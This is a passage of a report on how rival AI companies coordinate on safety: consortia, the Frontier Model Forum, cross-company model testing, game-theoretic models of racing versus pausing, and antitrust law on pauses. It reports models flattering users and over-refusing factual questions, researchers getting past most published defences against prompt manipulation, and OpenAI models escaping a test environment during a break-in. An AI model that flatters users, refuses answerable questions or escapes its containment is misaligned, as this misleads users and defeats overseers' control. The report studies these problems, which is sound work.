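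The model leaves out one benefit of safety research. If a rival learns how to stop its AI systems from deceiving people, a disaster that would hurt everyone becomes less likely. A company can therefore gain from its rival's safety research even if none of it leaks, so coordination is more likely to increase such research.

### Chipmakers in Japan and the United States

Japan's VLSI (very large-scale integration) project, on putting very many components on one chip, made joint research famous. From 1976 to 1980, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba worked together on ways to make advanced chips, and the government paid about 40% of the cost. The five companies shared one laboratory but did most of the work in their own. In the following decade, Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) reports that people in both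 countries thought the project had greatly advanced Japanese chipmaking, though some later historians have questioned this. Because this was a single project with no comparison group, it cannot show how much the joint research helped.

Japan went on to sponsor many more research consortia, through which competing firms pay for and share research. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) examined about 145 of them, formed between 1980 and 1992. It compared the number of patents members had in each consortium's field before, during and after the project with the number held by similar firms that had not joined. Simple comparisons showed a large benefit, but the estimated benefit was only about 5% more patents in the strictest comparison, which controlled for lasting differences between firms and between projects.

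Consortia did best when their research was basic and their members worked on similar technology, so that they could learn from each other. Members' research managers rated how basic each consortium's research was, and a consortium one standard deviation above average produced roughly a third more patents per member. Consortia whose members sold competing products seemed to do worse, but the evidence for this was weaker. Budget size mattered surprisingly little.

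Members' lead in patenting shrank as the typical consortium neared its end, then grew again. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms were saving discoveries to patent later, because patents from the joint work often belonged to the consortium.

Fourteen American chipmakers responded by founding SEMATECH in 1987. Its budget was about $200 million a year, nearly half of it from the Defense Department. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, up to $15 million. In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared the research spending of members and other American chip companies from 1970 to 1993. They estimated that joining reduced a member's research spending by about 1.4% of its sales, or about $300 million a year for all the members in their sample.

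Irwin and Klenow thought SEMATECH's members were learning as much as before for less money. If 14 companies would each have run the same $1 million experiment, running it once and sharing the result saves $13 million. Intel, which contributed about $17 million a year, believed SEMATECH had saved it $200–300 million by improving production.

The estimate is shaky. The sample included only six of the 14 members, and Flamm and Wang found that just five of the 65 non-members in it made a similarly broad range of chips. They also found that the published article had swapped two sets of results and that one of its estimates was about a hundred times too large. When they corrected the errors, added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, the results became very uncertain, though they still suggested some fall in spending.

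Flamm and Wang add that sharing can lead firms to do more research. Suppose two firms must each spend 60 on groundwork before they can spend 30 on a product that will earn 80. Alone, each would lose 10, so neither starts. If they split the groundwork, each spends 60 in total and makes 20, so both go ahead. Something like this may have happened in Japan, where *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that firms that often joined consortia spent more on research and got more out of it.

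Lower spending is therefore weak evidence that SEMATECH slowed chipmaking, which it was meant to speed up. In 1992 it adopted a plan to shorten the time between generations of technology. The best evidence that it worked is that its members kept funding it after government funding ended in 1996.

### Bell's patents

Governments can also force a company to share. In 1956 the United States settled an antitrust case against the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephones, by making it license all its existing patents free of charge. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared later inventions that built on those patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other companies. The order led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

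According to an earlier version from Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), the order freed 7,820 patents, more than half of them in fields other than telephones. Over the next five years, other companies' inventions that built on these patents rose by 17%. The increase was 32% for start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% for large, old companies. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) found that use of the transistor, one of the technologies that spread, grew dramatically after Bell's parent company began to license it.

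Makers of telephone equipment could use the patents too, but they had almost nobody to sell to, because Bell's telephone companies bought from Bell's own factories and refused to connect other firms' telephones. The free patents helped newcomers only in markets where they could reach customers.

Bell's own research on the freed technologies declined, but not by enough to cancel the gains elsewhere. Watzinger and colleagues attribute this mild reaction to Bell being a regulated monopoly with a controlled rate of return. An AI company that depends on its lead to attract capital would probably cut its research more if it had to hand over its methods.

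### What AI companies share

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on it and later used them to challenge Google. Publishing such research speeds up development and usually intensifies rivalry, because it helps followers catch up. In Gan's model, complete and immediate publication would end the contest for the lead, but this kind of publishing is far more limited.

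The companies have also agreed on ways to connect AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using other software. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common format that lets a model use outside tools and data. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google said in April that it would support it. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

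A common protocol could cut the number of connections needed between ten developers' models and 1,000 programs from 10,000 to 1,010, because each developer and each program needs to support it only once. This brings useful agents to market sooner but does little to make the underlying models more capable. It also increases competition, because a business that has connected its software to Claude can switch to GPT with little extra work. However, a shared protocol creates a security risk, since the same weakness may appear in thousands of products.

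Investment and computing deals connect the companies more tightly. Court documents from early 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights. In November 2025 Microsoft, which already owned about 27% of OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. In the same deal, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. That month OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing power from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

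Owning part of a rival slightly weakens competition. If a customer worth $100 in profit leaves Gemini for Claude, a 14% stake in Anthropic returns $14 of the loss to Google. This gives Google slightly less reason to compete with Claude for customers, but doesn't change its incentive to compete with ChatGPT. Anthropic's incentive doesn't change either, because it owns no part of Google.

Investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia in Anthropic and OpenAI do more to speed up AI development than to reduce competition. The money lets both developers train larger models than they could otherwise afford and keeps both competing. An investor that owned parts of two ordinary competitors might want them to compete less, but these three companies sell computing power or chips, and they earn more when every developer buys more.

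### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum supports outside safety research and helps members agree on good practices, such as how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, attempts to attack or misuse models, and dangerous abilities. If one company discovers a way to trick its model into ignoring its safeguards, the others can check whether it works on theirs. Sharing such a discovery reveals little of commercial value, which makes it easier for rivals to cooperate.

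Outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few of its details are public. The forum does not publish how many warnings members have exchanged or what they did about them. Felstead listed only four of the ten main developers as members: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The list did not include xAI or any Chinese company.

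Members have a stronger reason to share information when doing so also protects their business. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to detect distillation by Chinese companies, which shows that the forum can handle sensitive information when its members want it to. Detecting distillation may keep dangerous abilities from spreading to developers with weaker safeguards, but it also holds back competitors.

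The same month, Anthropic gave Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic did not share how it built the model, so the arrangement improved security without helping rivals catch up.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its models' outer safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

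When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, neither company's models did better at everything. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most respects, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests. Models from both companies sometimes flattered users or encouraged their delusions. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following their developer's rules when a user tried to override them. Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of difficult factual questions, whereas OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

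The main benefit of companies testing each other's models is a second set of tests, which may reveal problems that a company misses because it has trained its models to pass its own tests. A rival also has the expertise to test a model properly and little reason to play down the problems it finds.

Askell and colleagues argue that companies cooperate more readily when they have little to lose if the other side does not reciprocate. This exercise met that condition, because both companies ran their tests at about the same time and on models that were already on sale. Testing models already on sale also meant that the exercise could not have delayed a launch. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, was not included. Testing unreleased models would do more for safety, but it would also show a competitor what a company planned to release and when.

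The companies remained rivals during the tests. In early August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of use, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. The companies kept their rivalry separate from safety testing in at least one exercise.

Individual researchers at competing companies also work together. In October 2025 a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere examined 12 published defences against attempts to manipulate language models. Using attacks designed for each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The companies learned which defences not to rely on without having to slow down.

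Joint safety research can make AI advance faster. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They wanted systems to do what people intend when nobody can write the goal as a formula. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off Google's code red.

### Nuclear operators and airlines

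American nuclear operators have a much stronger system. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other operators. It keeps the team's detailed report confidential so that people speak freely, but tells the heads of all the companies how the plants compare.

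The operators have a financial reason to care about the safety of each other's plants. Under American law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other plants must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe up to about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The operators' joint insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Unlike AI companies, most operators in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they could help each other without losing customers.

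Peer pressure alone was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was to blame, and its two top executives left in early 1988. Joseph Rees, who told this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argued that INPO's influence depended on the regulator behind it.

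The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but regulators also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and owners lost money whenever a plant stopped. The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor.

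Airlines are a closer comparison for AI companies because they compete for the same passengers. Since 2007, American airlines have pooled flight recordings and employees' safety reports in a system called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. An independent non-profit, MITRE, holds the data and removes names, so no airline can use it to embarrass a rival. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally does not punish people who report their own honest mistakes. Airlines also have a commercial reason to take part, since a crash can frighten passengers away from flying altogether.

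Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a scheduled US airline killed more than one person. Better aircraft and training contributed to this record, so it was not all due to shared data. Then an army helicopter and an airliner collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other at that airport. The FAA had this data but had not acted on the pattern.

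AI companies have parts of the safety systems used in aviation and nuclear power. An accident at one company could lead to strict rules for all of them, much as a crash can hurt every airline, and the tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models resemble an INPO visit to a nuclear plant. But no law makes one AI company pay for another's accident, and a company may gain customers from a rival's accident. The Frontier Model Forum does not inspect or rate its members. A company that reports a dangerous incident has no general protection like the FAA's, so its report could be used against it in a lawsuit.

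Some of this would be easy to copy. An independent body could collect incident reports and remove the companies' names, as MITRE does, without any company revealing how it trains its models. A joint insurance fund would be harder to set up, because nobody knows how to price the risk of a catastrophe, but it would give each developer a financial reason to check on the others. The largest gap is that no American agency licenses AI models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, so a developer that ignored its peers for years, as Peach Bottom's owner did, could keep operating.

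## When rivals would hold back without being forced to

Two companies may slow down without a law or treaty if the danger is high enough, each can see what the other is building, and safety researchers make good use of the extra time. But racing and restraint are often both stable, so companies can end up racing even though each would prefer that both slowed down.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange to ask why coordination is hard. In a later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, they ask when companies that care only about profit would coordinate anyway.

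### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In the later paper, Fudenberg and Koh imagine two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant speed *g*, slower than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the yearly rate of such a disaster is called the hazard.

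A firm's yearly profit is exp(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. The own effect, α, is larger than the rival effect, β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies:

- Racing: the firm always develops at full speed.
- Pacing: firms that are level advance to the threshold and then move along it at speed *g*. If they are already past it, they pause until safety catches up, unless it is too far behind. A firm that trails its rival races until it draws level, and the leader decides whether and when to wait.

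Suppose *g* is 0.5, α is 0.3, β is 0.2 and the discount rate *r* is 0.2 a year. Suppose also that the hazard, λ, is the same at any distance above the threshold. For two firms starting level on the threshold, the value of all future profits, as a multiple of this year's profit, is

- both pace: 1 / [*r* − *g*(α − β)] = 1 / 0.15 = 6.67
- both race: 1 / [*r* − (α − β) + λ] = 1 / (0.1 + λ)

Racing makes profits grow by 10% a year instead of 5%, but exposes them to the hazard.

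| Hazard (a year) | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Stable strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.33 | 6.67 | Racing |
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 6.67 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.08 | 5.56 | 6.67 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 3.33 | 6.67 | Pacing |

The two middle columns show only which outcome the firms jointly prefer. A strategy is stable, or an equilibrium, if neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour while the other sticks to the strategy. Permanent pacing is not stable when the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 0.05, because either firm can do better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing stops being stable when the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, or 0.15. A leader on the threshold can keep the danger at zero by slowing to speed *g*, since only the leader's capability creates danger. It gives up 15% a year in growth by doing so, and would rather slow down for a while than face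 a hazard above that, even if its rival never slows.

Between the cutoffs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If two evenly matched firms are racing and only one slows down, the other takes the lead and the danger stays the same. Both therefore keep racing and get 5.56, when they could have had 6.67 by both slowing down. Trust would solve this problem, but not the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)*, which models two countries, credits Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, with the argument that the race to build AI far beyond human ability is a trust dilemma of this kind.

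### What the cutoffs assume

The cutoffs apply to firms that react only to how capable each firm is now and where the safety threshold stands. Firms that also react to past behaviour have more options. Fudenberg and Koh's proof that these firms always race below the lower cutoff requires *r* + λ to be greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example, *r* + λ would have to exceed 1.3, far above its actual value, so the proof does not rule out other patterns.

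Firms that hold back may still take some risks. At a hazard of 0.08, the example meets the conditions for an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing.

The firms' interests also differ from the public's. With a hazard just under 0.05, they race even though the chance of disaster within ten years is almost 40%. They count only their own lost profits, and would hold back at lower levels of danger if they also cared about harm to others.

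Faster safety research favours pacing, because the firms then give up less growth by staying safe. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and at a hazard of 0.08 racing would no longer be stable. But in Gan's model, more productive safety research makes labs race harder. Fudenberg and Koh's result is also weaker if the danger grows gradually with distance above the threshold, because racing can then remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

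In the model, safety research progresses at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. In reality, the firms do much of that research, and some of it requires studying strong AI models. If slowing down also slowed safety research, pacing would be worth less than the formula implies.

Starting above the threshold also makes restraint harder, because existing models stay dangerous during a pause and profits stop growing. In the example, two equally advanced firms facing a hazard of 0.08 would wait for safety research only if it could catch up within about 1.6 years. At a hazard of 0.20, they would wait up to four years. A company that thinks safety research is a decade behind may see less reason to pause than one that thinks it is a year behind.

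### Hidden models

In the setup described so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. They assume that rivals learn about the model only when it is deployed.

A firm can now race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead it can keep. With a two-year lag and *g* at 0.5, that lead would equal a year's work at top speed.

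In the example, firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.08 only if the lag is at most about 2.2 years. At 0.06 the limit is about eight months, and at 0.05 any lag is too long. Above 0.15, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag is, because racing alone would be too dangerous even for a firm whose cheating went undetected.

The figures are invented, but lags this long do occur. Anthropic had its first version of Claude for about a year before releasing it, and one outside tester had six months with GPT-4. Withholding a dangerous model also lengthens the lag, so a safety decision can leave rivals less sure that the company is holding back. The company could avoid this by disclosing what the model can do or letting evaluators work inside the company.

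In the model, a hidden system causes no danger until it is deployed. But the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, shows that a system can be dangerous before then. Secrecy can therefore do more harm than the calculation implies, because it hides this danger as well as the cheating.

### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* considers firms that develop a technology at full speed until they stop permanently. In its model, developing the technology is dangerous, but using what already exists is safe. The hazard rises as the technology advances, so the firms have to decide how far to develop it before stopping.

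If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop, but later than they would if they could agree on a date. Suppose the profit effects are the same as before, and the hazard starts at 5% a year and grows by 40% a year. Two firms that could commit to a common date would stop after 1.7 years, when the hazard reached α − β, or 0.1, with a 12% chance of disaster by then. Without a commitment, each continues until the hazard reaches α, or 0.3, because it ignores the profit its rival loses from its progress. They stop after 4.5 years, with a 46% chance of disaster by then.

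If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, there can also be an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops. A firm that stops first loses ground, and the danger remains because its rival, unaware of the stop, keeps developing.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm fears its rival may be unwilling to stop, whatever happens. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or never. With high trust, two willing firms will probably stop.

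Better monitoring can make matters worse before it makes them better. In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. That is enough for the firms to hold back only because the danger is extreme, with disaster expected after one unit of time on average.

- If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, the firms can both stop on an agreed date, because waiting for confirmation would be too dangerous.
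- If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, each would rather keep going until it knows the other has stopped, so neither stops.
- If it takes less than 0.6 units, a firm can afford to stop first, because a willing rival will soon follow.

Whether firms would hold back depends heavily on whether stopping ends the danger. If the technology stays dangerous after development ends, firms weigh the gain from going further only against the danger it would add. They then have no reason to stop if the danger is severe but no longer rising. Raising the danger by the same amount at every level of technology even prolongs the race, because firms that already expect disaster have less to lose.

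AI companies can also restart after stopping. OpenAI paused part of its training for only two weeks in the summer of 2026. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the threat of resuming may persuade firms to stop earlier, but it can also keep them racing past the point where they would otherwise have stopped. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is the better guide to temporary slowdowns.

### Disagreement, newcomers and outsiders

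Both papers assume that the firms agree on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose instead that in the pacing example firm A puts the hazard at 0.08 and firm B puts it at 0.02. B expects 8.33 from racing and 6.67 from pacing, so it races. A would have preferred joint restraint, but its estimate is below the upper cutoff of 0.15, so A races too. B's estimate decides the outcome even if A's is correct. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* calls this the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious developer determines what happens to everyone.

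The curse gets worse with more firms. If the true hazard is 0.08 and each firm independently has a 10% chance of estimating it at below 0.05, the chance that at least one firm insists on racing is 19% with two firms and 41% with five. Firms could bring their estimates closer together by sharing evidence about dangerous behaviour, as members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to do.

Firms can hold back even when there are many of them. In *Racing to Ruin*, the upper limit on how far firms go holds for any number of firms if stopping is permanent and everyone sees it at once. Each firm that stops knows the others will notice, and the last one left then prefers to stop too. But each additional firm has to be monitored and might never stop.

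A newcomer that starts behind adds no danger at first, because the danger depends only on the leader's capability. If the leaders slow to half speed, a newcomer that is one year behind and moving at full speed catches up in two years. If it doesn't join them by then, their restraint will have gained only two years.

The same applies to companies abroad. Axios reported in July 2026 that American laboratories and policymakers feared China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. On the August figures used earlier, American companies working at half speed would have lost their lead in about nine months if Chinese companies had kept their pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival that catches up faces the same danger and may choose to hold back. An outsider that thinks the danger is small, or values the lead for military reasons, would not hold back.

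*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic. It argues that greater danger does not deter racing at all, because waiting does not protect a firm from a shared catastrophe. Its model assumes that the winner takes everything and that the rival is already accelerating and will not respond if the firm holds back. It predicts that smaller disasters would not work as warnings, because the winner would still take everything. But it also describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, set before a race begins, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

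The disagreement therefore comes from different assumptions about whether second place is worth having and whether rivals respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit better for now, because AI companies that lose the lead still keep customers, but automated AI research could change that.

Some evidence suggests that competitors respond to each other. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the players who copied their opponents also tended to continue as they had begun. If companies behave similarly, their first few moves could determine whether they settle into racing or holding back.

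### Can one firm's promise slow the others?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm slows its competitors if it convinces them that it is being cautious, using a model in which each firm decides only once how to divide its resources. In Gan's model, when there are only two labs, a small act of restraint by one always slows the other. With three labs, the others slow only if the winner's prize is more than three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. With four, the prize must be more than eight times that amount.

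Anthropic has been sceptical of acting alone. It wrote, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is".

The pacing example supports that doubt if the promise is unconditional. Suppose the hazard is 0.08 and one of two level firms promises to keep to the safety threshold forever, whatever its rival does. The rival can race without fear of retaliation, and its profits are worth 12.5, compared with the 6.67 it would get from pacing. The firm that promised gets 3.03, less than the 5.56 it would get in an ordinary race.

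A conditional promise works better. If each firm keeps to the threshold only while the other does, and races after any departure, a firm gets 6.67 by pacing and 5.56 by cheating. No court has to enforce the promise, but each firm must be able to see what the other is doing and believe that the other would retaliate.

A leading company can try restraint first without losing much. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, finds that the rival will not reciprocate, and goes back to racing. It ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. The loss would be larger if the leader could never regain its lead once the rival caught up.

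## Agreements to slow down, and competition law

On 12 September 2026, leaders of four American developers publicly called for AI to advance more slowly or endorsed an essay making that case. The firmest promise any of them made that day was to let outsiders inspect their work, which does not limit anyone's speed. An agreement to slow down might be illegal, because American courts usually rule against agreements between competitors to restrict output, whatever the reason. Critics who call such an agreement a cartel can cite two groups of carmakers accused of jointly holding back pollution controls, while supporters can cite the biologists who suspended risky experiments in 1974.

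### Eight years of promises

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 contains the earliest promise of this kind. In a clause quoted by Felstead, OpenAI said it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to help a safety-minded project that came close to human-level AI first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, so no rival could hold it to the promise. In November 2023, just after dismissing Sam Altman, OpenAI's board reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger, but Anthropic declined.

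In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with threats to human survival, published the open letter that Elon Musk signed, which called for a pause of at least six months and asked governments to step in if laboratories did not stop. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that none could be confident the others would follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives another reason for rejecting the idea at the time: the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal about those dangers from today's models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

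In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. The companies would also need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic's statement of what it expects to do is weaker than a promise, and nobody has yet built the means of checking compliance.

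*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that AI company employees signed in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, but it did not commit any company to anything. John Schulman added that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

Amodei's September essay went further. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a more capable version of the swarm of AI agents that broke into Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan has three steps:

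- Each company gives outside evaluators the access an employee would have. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that they would get offices, badges and company laptops.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

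Amodei committed Anthropic to taking the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting training, and that some kinds of coordination in the second step would need government help for legal reasons.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records the replies. Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier, and according to ABC News he said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Neither Musk nor Hassabis promised anything specific. Berkowitz thought the companies might be trying to avoid a harsher crackdown, since members of Congress were demanding action 51 days before an election.

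Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House has backed similar steps in an accord with the industry. Parekh reports that Anthropic is also running a 14-day version of a "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI. But 58 days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released a model that set the record on Epoch AI's index, about five months ahead of the central trend. Much of the work on that model was probably done before the essay, so its release does not show whether the company has slowed down since.

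### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would outlaw most business contracts, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has applied it only to unreasonable restraints.

A court first asks whether separate companies made an agreement. A company that slows down on its own does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. Rivals may also watch each other and behave alike without agreeing to.

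If there was an agreement, the court applies one of two tests. Under the rule of reason, it weighs the agreement's benefits against its harm. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement damages competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that they could have achieved the same benefit with less damage. Under the per se rule, a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, are illegal whatever the companies' reasons, so the plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed.

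A joint pause looks like a limit on output, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court described output limits as ordinarily illegal per se. But the Court applied the rule of reason to the limits on televised college football in that case, because teams cannot hold a league without agreeing on some things, and the NCAA still lost. AI companies would find it harder to argue that their product depends on agreement, since they have sold it for years without one.

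A safety argument could fail even under the rule of reason, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to compete for work on price, arguing that clients would otherwise choose cheap engineers whose poor designs would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition is good for the country, and courts could not make an exception for an industry that considered competition dangerous. Courts therefore count only benefits to competition. Companies that publish comparable safety tests can claim such a benefit, because the tests help buyers choose, but preventing a catastrophe is not a benefit to competition.

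Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not party to any sale. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. A better distinction is how much competition the agreement restricts. The engineers in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* banned price bidding for every job, including safe ones, while AI companies could limit a pause to models that fail a test for a specific danger.

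The cost of losing may stop companies from testing these arguments. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses, and they can demand the whole sum from any one of the companies. State governments can sue even if the federal government approves of the agreement. Felstead thinks a company's lawyers might advise against a pause for these reasons alone, even if the pause had a good chance of surviving in court.

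Since 1961, the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. AI developers can therefore jointly ask Congress for a law that limits how fast all of them can develop AI.

### Four ways to arrange a pause

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a detailed scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it, and the other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. Researchers then study the danger and find ways to reduce it, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could take four forms. The legal risks in the table are Felstead's assessments.

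| Form | What makes developers stop | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure, with each developer deciding alone | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's own contract with one auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Easier to defend than a direct agreement, but still risky |
| Agreement | A contract between the developers | High, because a court could find it illegal per se |
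| Law | A statute that requires pauses | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Of the forms of slowdown that developers could adopt themselves, the one with the least legal risk is also the least likely to work. In the models of voluntary restraint described earlier, firms hold back when they can see what their rivals are doing and expect them to retaliate against cheating. To create these conditions, companies would promise to stop, notify each other, allow inspections and punish anyone who broke the promise. Felstead points out that a plaintiff could use each of these steps to prove that an agreement existed.

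A shared auditor only partly solves the problem, because one developer's failed test still stops another developer's work. Separate contracts do not always protect companies either. In 2015 a federal appeals court found that Apple had organised a conspiracy among five publishers to raise the price of e-books, even though each publisher had its own contract with Apple.

The auditor could instead publish what it finds and leave each developer to decide what to do. Amodei's embedded evaluators could work this way. If a company saw a trustworthy report that its rival had slowed down, it would have less reason to hurry, and neither would have promised the other anything. The reports would have to leave out prices, launch dates and technical secrets, because exchanging sensitive commercial information can itself break the law.

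### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all such subscribers in the United States. Their only claim is that the companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. They ask for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

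The plaintiffs say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed their agreement in public, whereas plaintiffs in cartel cases usually have to uncover secret meetings. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint contains no internal documents and relies on executives' statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had started cooperating some weeks earlier.

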